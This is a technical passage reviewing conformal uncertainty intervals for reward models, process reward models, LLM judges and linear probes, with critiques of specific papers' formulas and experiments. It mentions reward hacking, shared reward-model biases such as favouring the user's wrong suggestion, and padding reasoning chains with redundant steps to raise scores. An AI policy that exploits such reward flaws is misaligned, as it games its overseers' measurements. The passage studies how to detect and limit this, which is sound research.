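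The method's coverage proof can fail where annotators disagree. It requires the narrowest run of m blocks to lie inside the narrowest run of m + 1 blocks, which may not hold when ratings cluster at both ends of the scale. For example, if four consecutive blocks on a scale from 0 to 4 have widths of 0.2, 2.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the narrowest single block runs from 0 to 0.2, but the narrowest pair runs from 3 to 4. The one-block interval then contains a rating of 0.1, but the two-block interval misses it.

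Another weakness is that training doesn't determine how far out the outermost quantiles should be. At level 0, the loss is zero for any value below all the ratings, and at level 1, it is zero for any value above them. An interval covering nine of the ten blocks must include at least one of these quantiles, so its width is partly arbitrary.

Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches the target for almost every individual response as the calibration set grows. But the proof assumes that the ratings of each response have a single peak and that the learned quantiles are close to the true ones. If the quantiles are accurate, the widths must be informative, so the theorem doesn't show whether they are informative for unfamiliar responses, where the quantiles may be wrong.

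### Errors on the half with the narrowest intervals

The experiments used three data sets: HelpSteer, with ratings of helpfulness; UltraFeedback, with overall ratings from an AI model; and PKU-SafeRLHF, with ratings of how severe a response's harm is. Pan and colleagues kept a fifth of each training set for calibration and set α to 0.1. They built every method on the same Llama 3 reward model to make the comparison fair. The table gives the mean squared error of seven of the methods on the 50% of test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

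| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| constant-width conformal | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| conformalised quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| CLEAR | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.060 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The second row should match the first, because constant-width intervals can't rank responses and their "most certain" half is therefore arbitrary. Yet its error is lower than the random half's on all three data sets. The methods may have trained different predictors, and this one may happen to be more accurate. Alternatively, sorting programs often leave ties in their original order, so the "most certain" half may be the first half of the test file, which may be easier than the second. The improvement over the random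 half is 30% of UARM's on HelpSteer, 12% on UltraFeedback and 9% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and none of it comes from the widths.

Better predictors could conceivably explain the whole improvement on HelpSteer, but on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, UARM's widths almost certainly carry information about the errors. Pan and colleagues report errors only for the retained half, so we can't compare it with the rest. But if the widths were useless, UARM's error on the whole test set would be about the same as on the retained half. Its overall squared error would then have to be 3.5 times smaller than the constant-width predictor's on UltraFeedback and about 12 times smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is implausible for models built on the same base. On HelpSteer, it would have to be only 29% lower.

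Some of this information may be simple. We can work out the variance of the ratings in each retained half from the reported squared error and R². On UltraFeedback it is about 3.4 for a random half, 1.9 for UARM's half, 1.3 for the ensemble's and 1.1 for conformalised quantile regression's. All three methods therefore retained responses whose ratings were closer to one another, and for these even a constant guess would have a fairly small error. A flag based on the score alone might achieve part of the same effect. The lower variance wouldn't explain everything, since in UARM's half it is 45% lower than in a random half, while the squared error is 74% lower.

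Quantiles alone don't guarantee a useful ranking. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the half that conformalised quantile regression retained had a mean absolute error of 0.305, worse than the 0.206 for a random half. The half that UARM retained had an error of 0.016.

A fairer test would rank the same scores by each method's interval widths. It would also report how many of the worst errors fall in the widest 5% of intervals, because the average error in the narrowest half can be low even if most of the worst errors have intervals only slightly wider than the median.

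### Using the widths to train a policy

Pan and colleagues designed UARM for group relative policy optimisation, in which a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. They shrink the advantage of responses with wide intervals. Let wᵢ be the full width of the interval for response i, and let z be the normal quantile for the chosen coverage, which is 1.645 at 90%. The noise variance of the score is set to

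sᵢ² = (wᵢ / z)².

Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the scores in the group leaves the signal variance S², which has a floor just above zero. The new advantage is

S² / (S² + sᵢ²) · (rᵢ − r̄) / S,

where rᵢ is the response's score and r̄ is the ordinary average for the group. The first factor is close to 1 for narrow intervals and close to 0 for very wide ones.

The noise formula appears to be missing a factor of 2. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends z = 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, so its full width wᵢ is 2z standard deviations, and the noise variance should be (wᵢ / 2z)². The published formula gives a variance four times too large.

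The four responses from the introduction illustrate the effect. The good response scored 8.0, the bad one scored 20.0 and the average was 9.0. The advantages there imply a variance of about 44. Suppose the interval widths correspond to a true noise standard deviation of 6 for the bad response and 1 for the other three.

| Method | Advantage of the good response | Advantage of the bad response |
|---|---|---|
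| ordinary | −0.15 | +1.66 |
| noise from half the width | −0.17 | +0.92 |
| noise from the full width, as published | −0.25 | +0.16 |

The published formula suppresses the bad response more strongly, which happens to help here. The good response still gets a penalty under both versions, because the 20.0 counts in full towards the average. If the bad response's noise had a standard deviation of 7, the published formula would give an average noise variance of 52. This is more than the group's total variance, so all four advantages would be almost zero and the policy would learn almost nothing from the group. With half the width, the average would be only 13.

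The formula also treats every wide interval as measurement error in the score. But when annotators disagree about a response, its interval can be wide even if the reward model accurately predicts their average rating. UARM then reduces the response's influence without good reason.

Pan and colleagues state that UARM improves alignment and reduces reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. But their results tables cover only offline prediction, and they leave broader tests of online training to future work. They also warn that severe distribution shift during policy training may make the intervals less reliable, because the calibration data come from the reward model's training distribution. The experiments therefore don't show whether the widths still track errors on the responses that a policy learns to produce, which are the ones UARM is supposed to catch.

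### Weighting the preference data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, apply conformal prediction earlier, to the answers that an AI evaluator compares. They reason that a preference between two unreliable answers means little. In the main version of their method, they sample several answers to each prompt and treat an answer as more reliable if it comes up often or resembles the most frequent one. They use 100 calibration examples to construct sets of answers with 50% and 80% coverage. During training, they multiply each preference pair's loss by a weight that depends on which sets its two answers belong to.

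Weighting slightly improved the results in all 18 combinations of three language models, three data sets and two training methods. GPT-4o graded the outputs, and the gains ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100.

The weights are hard to interpret, though. An 80% coverage level means the set contains a correct answer 80% of the time, not that each answer in the set has an 80% chance of being correct. Chen and colleagues treat the set with higher coverage as the more reliable one, but raising the coverage lets in less typical answers. A language model can also repeat a mistake in most of its samples, which would make that mistake look reliable. To test whether the weights identify bad preference labels, one could shuffle the weights among the pairs and see whether the gain disappears.

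### Which uncertainty estimates work for comparisons?

For reward models trained on comparisons, we can still ask whether uncertainty marks the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four estimates of uncertainty:

- the spread of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model;
- the spread of eight versions of a language model, each with its own low-rank adapter (a small set of trainable additions to the weights);
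- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs;
- a Bayesian linear head, which is a single linear layer that keeps track of how uncertain its own weights are.

A pair counts as uncertain if the intervals of its two responses overlap. The simplest form of the study's ranking score is the share of correctly ranked pairs that don't overlap minus the share of wrongly ranked pairs that don't, which equals the flag's recall minus its false-alarm rate. If 60% of the wrongly ranked pairs overlap and 30% of the correctly ranked ones do, the score is 0.3. The version in the main comparison also rewards accuracy, so a method can score higher by making fewer mistakes, even if it flags them no better.

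No estimate was best in every setting. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of estimate. The Bayesian head and the small networks did well on top of a language model that was already a trained reward model. On top of a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which also change the language model itself. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence. A developer therefore has to test candidates for σ on the reward model in question rather than choose one from a published ranking.

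The calibration results separate the methods less clearly. The study penalises an upper bound on the probability of winning only if it is too low, and a lower bound only if it is too high. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would therefore score perfectly without flagging anything useful. The widths also depend on scaling factors (2 for the small networks and dropout, 0.5 for the Bayesian head) that do not come from conformal calibration. Larger factors make the intervals overlap in more pairs.

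Like a distance-based σ, the Bayesian head can't detect a bias that the reward model learned from plentiful data. Its uncertainty for a response with internal representation z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, with z⁺ for the winner and z⁻ for the loser, and λ is a constant. Swapping the winner and loser of a pair doesn't change its term, so u depends on which responses the annotators compared but not on which ones they preferred.

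Ensembles trained on comparisons need a correction before their spread can serve as σ, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 2, and another gives them 11 and 12. The members agree on the comparison, but their rewards for each response have a large spread. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred around zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

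### Scores for steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores a partly finished solution instead of a complete response. Its score is often read as the probability that a language model will reach the correct answer from there. Researchers can check a score read this way by letting the language model finish the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test process reward models on mathematics problems and found that their scores were usually too high. Park and colleagues then replaced the output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and trained it on solutions to 500 problems. The table gives the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted and measured success rates, for three of the six language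 models they tested. MATH500 resembles the training problems, while AIME consists of harder competition problems.

| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Before the change, the error was larger on AIME for five of the six language models. For R1-Qwen-7B, the typical error there was 64 percentage points, and overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error. The new output layer reduced the Brier score in every case, but another calibration measure got slightly worse for two models on MATH500. The large improvements on AIME are also easier to achieve than they look, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems and a model that always predicted failure would also have a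 very low Brier score.

Simple corrections such as temperature scaling, which adjust all scores by the same rule, usually did worse on AIME. They change two equally high scores by the same amount, whereas the new layer can use the content of each solution.

Park and colleagues used the lower quantiles to decide how many solutions to generate for each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

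log(0.01) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. This gives two attempts for p = 0.9 and 44 for p = 0.1. With the original, inflated scores, the method generated only about one solution per problem on MATH500, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the problems. With the 10% quantile as p, it generated 41 on average and solved 46%, close to the 48% it solved with a fixed budget of 64.

The lower bounds are useful for setting a budget, but we can't infer from this whether wide intervals mark large errors. If the language model is almost certain to fail, the lower bound is near zero and the budget is large, but the interval should be narrow. Park and colleagues' main results are about calibration and budgets, and do not relate the width of the intervals to the size of the errors.

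### Unfamiliar problems and a different policy

In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a process reward model into two parts. Let p₁(x) be the probability that the language model behind the training labels completes a partial solution x correctly, and p₂(x) the same probability for the language model now in use. If r(x) is the score, then

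r(x) − p₂(x) = [r(x) − p₁(x)] + [p₁(x) − p₂(x)].

The first part is the reward model's own error, and the second comes from the change of language model.

To study the first part, they trained a process reward model on visual mathematics problems and left one set of geometry problems out of the training data. On held-out problems from a familiar source, the model's errors varied but were centred on zero. On the geometry problems, the errors were substantially larger. A good σ could in principle detect this kind of error, because the problems are unfamiliar.

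When a weaker language model completed the solutions, the reward model overestimated its success even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones. A σ computed from the partial solution alone can't reflect this, because x is the same whichever language model continues it. Suppose the original model completes a solution correctly 80% of the time and the weaker one 30% of the time. An ensemble trained on the original labels might give scores of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. The small spread would be appropriate for the original model, but for the weaker one the score would be too high by 0.5. New calibration data from the weaker model would widen all the intervals without changing their order by width.

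Qiao and colleagues respond by changing the score. They train an ensemble and, for each input, give more weight to the members that a second network predicts will be most reliable, then shift weight towards the members with lower scores. On four benchmarks, this reduced the average Brier score from 0.209 for a standard process reward model to 0.173, and overestimates still accounted for about 85% of the remaining error. The new score is a weighted average of the members' scores, so it can't fall below the lowest of them and would be at least 0.79 in the example above.

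### Errors that reward models share

Every member of an ensemble can share an error, as with the change of language model. Earlier research on using ensembles to limit reward hacking had found other shared errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging results. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because in some cases all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the members' base models came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. This supports the earlier argument that a new random seed for fine-tuning leaves many faults in place.

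More recent reward models still share biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one that led a major benchmark. All five gave wrong answers higher rewards when they were stated directly than when the same answers came with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

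They also tested what happens when the user suggests a wrong answer, using for each reward model only the questions on which it ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion. With the suggestion, the models favoured the user's answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. We can't tell from these rates alone how well an ensemble's disagreement would flag the errors. If all five models had faced the same questions and failed independently, they would all have been wrong together on only about 1% of them, and there would usually be some disagreement to detect. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, they would all have been wrong together on 24%.

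Length had a less uniform effect. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model chose the correct solution over a wrong one more often when the correct one had been expanded. Several newer models did so less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias towards long answers. An ensemble of old and new models might therefore disagree about long answers and flag them, but an ensemble of only newer models could share the overcorrection and give such answers narrow intervals.

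Deliberate manipulation is another difficulty. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added redundant steps to reasoning chains without changing the final answers. This raised one process reward model's score by more than 10% on about 48% of the chains.

If a bias has a known direction, one can remove it from the score without an interval. Fein and colleagues took the average internal representation of long correct solutions, subtracted that of short ones, and removed the resulting direction from the reward model's activations. In the oldest model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The approach did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing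 agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

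## Do wide intervals mark the errors of model judges?

A model judge is a language model or vision-language model that a developer prompts to grade outputs on a rating scale. Its scores can serve as rewards or, as in UltraFeedback, as ratings for training a reward model. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* that conformal intervals could make this kind of feedback more reliable.

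Judges are also convenient for testing flags because several public data sets include human ratings of the outputs, which let us compare the width of each interval with the judge's error. Of five studies that put conformal intervals around the scores of judges or similar evaluators, only two make this comparison. In both, wide intervals mark the tasks or criteria on which judges make large errors, but they barely separate accurate individual scores from inaccurate ones.

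### Sets that depend only on the score

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models grade summaries of 30 news articles from the SummEval data set. Eight systems had each summarised every article. Each judge scored every summary in whole numbers from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They took the true score to be the average of three annotators' ratings, rounded to a whole number.

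For each judge and criterion, they set a threshold q from the absolute errors on a calibration set, aiming for 90% coverage. If the judge's score is s, the prediction set contains every rating from 1 to 5 within q points of s. They used the number of ratings in the set to indicate how reliable the score was.

With all judges and criteria pooled, the rank correlation between set size and error was 0.576. Within each criterion, it was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. The pooled correlation is higher because of the same effect as in the example of translations and essays. Calibration sets the threshold for each judge and criterion from the errors for that pair, so criteria with larger errors get larger sets. The sets averaged about three ratings for relevance and almost five for fluency.

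Once the threshold is fixed, the size of the set depends only on the judge's score and the ends of the scale:

size = min(5, s + q) − max(1, s − q) + 1.

| Threshold q | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every set would contain 2q + 1 ratings if the scale had no ends, so this is the constant-width method. Sets differ in size only because the scale stops at 1 and 5.

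Such a flag is misleading for the worst errors. At threshold 2, only a score of 3 gets a set with all five ratings, but that score can't be off by more than two points. Errors of three or four points are possible only for the other scores, which all get smaller sets. If a judge gives 5 to a summary that people rate 1, the set is {3, 4, 5}, the same as for a correct 5.

Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a score if its set has at most two ratings, and considering human annotation if it has all five. At threshold 1, this rule accepts every score of 1 or 5. At threshold 2, it sends every score of 3 to a person. A developer who used the judge's scores as rewards would mostly need to check the high ones, but the rule sends a 5 to a person only if the threshold is 4.

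Set size can still correlate with error for a single judge and criterion. If people rate nearly every summary 5, a judge's score of 5 is usually right and gets a small set, while a score of 3 is usually two points too low and gets a large one. This may be why the correlation reached 0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B on consistency, the highest that Gupta and Kumar report for one judge and criterion. But the developer could get the same information from a list of the average error at each score.

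They also report that the average error rose steadily with set size in 13 of the 16 combinations of judge and criterion. This is a weak test because only two set sizes are possible at thresholds 1 and 3, so a combination passes there if the larger sets have a higher average error. They attribute the three exceptions to all the sets there having two or three ratings. That fits one exception, but the sets in the other two averaged 4.93 and 4.47 ratings.

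Gupta and Kumar conclude that set size reflects the difficulty of the document rather than noise in one judge, mainly because different judges tend to give large sets to the same summaries. The correlation between two judges' set sizes averaged 0.38 for fluency, 0.36 for relevance, 0.32 for consistency and 0.10 for coherence.

The formula allows a simpler reading. For a fixed threshold, size is a function of the score, so two judges agree on size when their scores are about equally far from the middle of the scale. They also agree on size when they give the same wrong score. Hard documents may well get middling scores, which would make both readings partly right, but agreement between judges can't distinguish between the two.

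The highest agreement, 0.81 between GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Small on fluency, also depends on very few summaries. Both judges' sets contained 4.99 ratings on average, so only about one set in a hundred left out any rating on the scale.

### Narrow intervals around a corrected score

Sheng and colleagues had already tested nine conformal methods on SummEval and other data sets, using three judges. The method they found best, R2CCP (regression-to-classification conformal prediction), does not put the interval around the judge's own score.

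1. Record the log-probability that the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5 at the point where it writes its score.
2. Train a small neural network to turn these five numbers into a probability distribution over human ratings.
3. On the calibration set, find the density that the distribution reaches at the actual rating in 90% of cases.
4. For a new output, report the range of ratings at which the density is at least that high, filling any gaps.

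R2CCP's intervals are adaptive, since a flatter distribution gives a wider interval. But R2CCP doesn't divide errors by a difficulty estimate σ, so its results don't necessarily carry over to difficulty-normalised intervals.

The table compares the two studies' results for GPT-4o mini, which both used as a judge. The set sizes are counts of ratings, and the other columns are in points on the rating scale. The last column is the error from using the midpoint of the R2CCP interval as the score.

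| Criterion | Average set size (Gupta and Kumar) | Average R2CCP width (Sheng and colleagues) | Average error of the judge's score | Average error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevance | 3.17 | 1.97 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| coherence | 4.51 | 2.62 | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| consistency | 4.76 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| fluency | 4.99 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 0.49 |

Gupta and Kumar find the largest prediction sets for fluency and consistency, and they advise scepticism about scores for these two criteria whichever model is the judge. Sheng and colleagues, however, find the narrowest intervals for the same criteria and describe judges as confident when they evaluate summaries, especially on fluency.

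Systematic error probably explains most of the reversal. The judge's fluency scores were off by almost two points on average, but a correction learned from the ratings removed three-quarters of this error. The threshold in the first study has to cover the whole error, whereas R2CCP first learns to correct the predictable part, so its intervals only have to cover the rest. The studies also used different prompts and numbers of summaries, but these differences seem too small to reverse the order.

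A narrow R2CCP interval therefore doesn't mean the judge's own score is reliable. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, a judge graded the same summary twice, giving it a 5 and then a 4. The intervals were almost identical, 4.61 to 5 and 4.63 to 5. The score of 4 lies outside the second interval, but a flag based on width would miss it because that interval is less than 0.4 points wide. A developer who wants to know whether the judge's score is wrong should check whether the interval contains it, or use the corrected score.

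A narrow interval also doesn't mean that the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones. For fluency, the rank correlation between the interval's midpoint and the human rating was only 0.33. Gupta and Kumar note that the summaries in SummEval are uniformly fluent. If nearly all the ratings are close to 5, a judge that gives every summary the same score also gets a narrow interval.

Sheng and colleagues call a wide interval a warning that a judge's score is unreliable, but their experiments don't test this. They report coverage, average width and the accuracy of the midpoints, but don't compare the width of each interval with the corresponding error.

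One of their experiments suggests that the warning can fail when the inputs change. They calibrated GPT-4o mini's consistency intervals on news summaries and applied them to summaries of dialogues. The intervals covered only 18% of the dialogue ratings, but their width didn't reveal this, since they averaged 0.54 points wide, compared with 0.69 on the news summaries. When they calibrated on dialogue summaries instead, the intervals had to be 1.84 points wide to cover 90% of the ratings.

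### Width and error for judges of images

The most direct evidence comes from *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026). They used R2CCP with three vision-language judges on 5,717 answers to questions about images, from 14 tasks such as reading charts and assessing the look of a picture. One annotator had rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table groups the answers by the error of one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B.

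| Error of the judge's score | Share of answers | Average width | Intervals that contain the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 32.6% | 2.98 | 99.8% |
| 1 point | 43.0% | 3.08 | 98.7% |
| 2 points | 16.0% | 3.12 | 84.3% |
| 3 points | 6.3% | 3.05 | 25.4% |
| 4 points | 2.0% | 2.89 | 5.7% |

The scores that were off by four points had the narrowest intervals on average, narrower even than those of the exactly correct scores. The average width varies by only 0.23 points across the five rows, on a scale where an interval can be 4 points wide. These are averages, so large errors could still be more common among the very widest intervals, but Kumar and colleagues don't report how many occur there.

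Overall coverage was 90%, as intended. Scores off by three or four points made up only 8% of all scores but about two-thirds of the misses. A marginal coverage guarantee allows this.

Part of the reason may be that four-point errors occur only at the ends of the scale, at scores of 1 and 5. When a judge confidently gives a bad answer a 5, the five log-probabilities can match those for a good answer, and R2CCP then produces the same interval near the top of the scale for both.

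Overrated answers matter most if the scores serve as rewards. On average, LLaVA-Critic scored answers that the annotator had rated 1 about 1.7 points too high. The intervals for these answers were 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.92 for answers rated 5, and contained the annotator's rating only 53% of the time.

When the intervals are extended to whole-number ratings, they contain the human rating in 97.8% of the cases where the judge is wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "recovering" the errors, and argue that it makes the intervals most useful when the judge is wrong. But the extended intervals average 3.60 points wide out of a possible 4, and intervals covering the whole scale would recover every error.

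Other conformal methods were even less useful for flagging. After this adjustment, conformalised quantile regression gave every answer an interval covering the full scale, so its widths couldn't rank the answers. Kumar and colleagues say this happened because the log-probabilities predict the quantiles of a human rating poorly.

### Widths that differ between tasks

Between tasks, width was much more informative. For LLaVA-Critic, the average width ranged from 2.08 points for judging the look of pictures to 3.50 for questions about infographics. Its scores were off by an average of 0.73 points in the first task and 1.19 in the second. Across all 14 tasks, the rank correlation between average width and average error was 0.87. Largely the same tasks had wide intervals for all three judges.

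Kumar and colleagues got these figures by fitting and calibrating R2CCP separately for each task, so the width of a task's intervals depended partly on its human ratings. In another experiment, which indicates how much this matters, they divided the tasks into three groups by difficulty and compared a single calibration with a separate one for each group, again extending the intervals to whole ratings.

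| Group of tasks | Average width, single calibration | Average width, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 3.55 | 2.96 |
| medium | 3.60 | 3.49 |
| hard | 3.63 | 3.78 |

When all tasks were calibrated together, the intervals were only 0.08 points wider for hard tasks than for easy ones. The judge's log-probabilities therefore contain little information even about which tasks are difficult, and most of the difference in width comes from calibrating the groups separately. A developer with enough ratings for separate calibration can also compute the judge's average error on each task and use it as the warning.

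Wide intervals on a task don't necessarily mean that the judge ranks answers badly. On chart questions, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, the highest of any task, although the intervals averaged 3.08 points. On a task based on Wikipedia images, the correlation was 0.16, although the intervals were narrower, averaging 2.38 points. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that judges can order answers correctly without scoring them accurately.

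The spread of the ratings could produce the same pattern. If ratings run evenly from 1 to 5, errors of about one point still leave a fairly high correlation. If nearly all the ratings are 4 or 5, the same errors can reduce the correlation to near zero, while the intervals can be narrow because there are so few likely ratings. The correlations also pool different questions, so they don't show how well the judge ranks answers to the same question.

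### How much of the width comes from the ratings?

Noisy ratings also widen intervals. Kumar and colleagues ran LLaVA-Critic with the same conformal method on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions, each with an average rating from at least three annotators. The intervals averaged 0.68 points, 4.5 times narrower than the 3.05 points on the first data set, and the judge's average error was about four times smaller, at 0.24 points.

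The two data sets differ in task and number of annotators, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain comes from cleaner ratings. Averaging several ratings is unlikely to be the main cause. If annotators' errors are independent, averaging three ratings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √3, or about 1.7. Even if all the error on the first data set were noise from its single annotator, making the intervals 4.5 times narrower would take about 20 annotators per answer.

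Clean ratings don't guarantee narrow intervals, because the judge matters as well. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the task and the quality of the ratings determine width more than the model does. But when they had Phi-4, a larger general-purpose model, score 924 of the same captions, its intervals averaged 3.60 points. Its scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.13, compared with 0.91 for LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers about images.

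A comparison with human annotators better shows what the ratings contribute. Sheng and colleagues treated one annotator's rating of each summary as the prediction and the average of all three annotators' ratings as the true value. For relevance, the conformal intervals were 2.00 points wide around the single human rating and 2.08 around GPT-4o mini's rating in the same run. For coherence, the widths were 2.00 for the human and 2.65 for GPT-4o mini. The comparison favours the human, whose own rating is part of the average. Even so, replacing the judge with a person would hardly have narrowed the intervals for relevance.

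Some wide intervals may therefore reflect label noise rather than mistakes by the judge. To separate the two, a developer could ask several annotators to rate each flagged output. If they agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong.

### Combining several judges

If judges make different mistakes, their disagreement could serve as a difficulty estimate. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) builds an interval from each of three judges and averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past. Finally, it moves both ends outwards by a constant Q′ from a further calibration set.

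The width of the combined interval is the weighted average of the judges' widths plus 2Q′, so it doesn't depend on how far apart their intervals are. Suppose two equally weighted judges give intervals of 1 to 2 and 4 to 5. The combined interval before the last step is 2.5 to 3.5, the same as if both judges had given 2.5 to 3.5. Liu nevertheless presents the combined width as a measure that captures variability among judges.

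The experiments report only coverage and average width, so they don't test whether wide combined intervals go with large errors. The coverage figures also raise doubts about the calculation. With one conformal method on a set of reasoning problems, the combined intervals covered 74.0% of the ratings, almost exactly the average of the three judges' own figures (73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%). The last calibration step should have raised coverage to at least 90% on average, whatever the quality of the judges' intervals. The code may have skipped that step or done it incorrectly.

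Kumar and colleagues also combined the judges by giving R2CCP the log-probabilities from all three at once. The intervals averaged 3.14 points, wider than the 2.85 from the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges added more noise than information. They didn't test whether the combination ranked errors better.

### A learned evaluator with normalised intervals

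Nguyen and Ghose (2026) use difficulty-normalised intervals in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*. A language model answers a checklist of 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about a summary, and a set of decision trees predicts a human rating from the answers. The trees are trained on SummEval's ratings, so the final evaluator is closer to a reward model than to a judge that writes a score directly. A residual model provides σ for the intervals.

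They flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in real completed checklists and compared the resulting intervals with those for unaltered summaries. The more answers they flipped, the wider the intervals became. Coverage on the unaltered summaries was close to 90%.

This is evidence that σ responds to unusual combinations of answers, but a real mistake can produce an ordinary one. If the language model fails to detect an invented fact in a summary, it answers every question about consistency favourably, as it would for an accurate summary. Since σ is computed from the answers alone, both summaries get the same predicted rating and interval.

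Nguyen and Ghose don't report whether the real summaries with wide intervals had larger errors. They held out 40% of the data for testing, and those summaries all have human ratings, so anyone with their results could check this without collecting new data.

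## Can such intervals show where a probe fails?

Difficulty-normalised intervals could show where a linear probe fails because the activations are unfamiliar, but they often can't show where it has learned the wrong feature. There seems to be no published experiment comparing the widths of such intervals with the errors of a probe on a language model. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from regression theory, tests of similar intervals on ordinary data, and experiments that test simpler flags on probes.

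### A difficulty estimate for linear probes

Intervals suit probes that predict a graded quantity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had language models answer each question 50 times and trained probes to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual shares reached 0.80 in one model, and R² on test questions reached 0.55. With an R² of 0.55, the standard deviation of the errors is about two-thirds that of the shares, so the intervals would have to be wide even for familiar questions.

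These probes use ridge regression. Let the rows of H be the training activations and let y hold their labels, with the averages subtracted from both. The weights are

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy,

where λ is a positive constant that keeps them small. The score for a new activation h is hᵀw plus the average label, and the matching difficulty estimate is

σ(h) = s√(1 + hᵀ(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹h).

- s is the standard deviation of the label noise, a common factor that calibration cancels out.
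- The 1 represents the noise in the new label, which would remain even if the weights were exactly right.
- HᵀH records how much the training activations vary in each direction.
- λI acts like a little extra training data in every direction, so that the inverse always exists.
- The whole product hᵀ(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹h is the ridge leverage of h. It is large when h extends far in a direction with little training data, where the weights are least certain.

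In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) obtain this formula as a special case of their method for neural networks. The last layer of such a network is in effect a linear probe on the layer below. They give the last layer's weights a normal distribution centred on the fitted values, calculate the variance this adds to the score, and add the noise variance.

Suppose a probe has 100 two-dimensional training activations, of which 49 lie at (1, 0), 49 at (−1, 0), one at (0, 1) and one at (0, −1). With λ = 2, the leverage of a new activation (h₁, h₂) is h₁²/100 + h₂²/4. Let s = 0.1 and q̂ = 2, and suppose the probe returns the scores in the table.

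| Activation | Leverage | σ | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 0.104 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.01 |
| (0, 3) | 2.25 | 0.180 | 0.60 | 0.24 to 0.96 |

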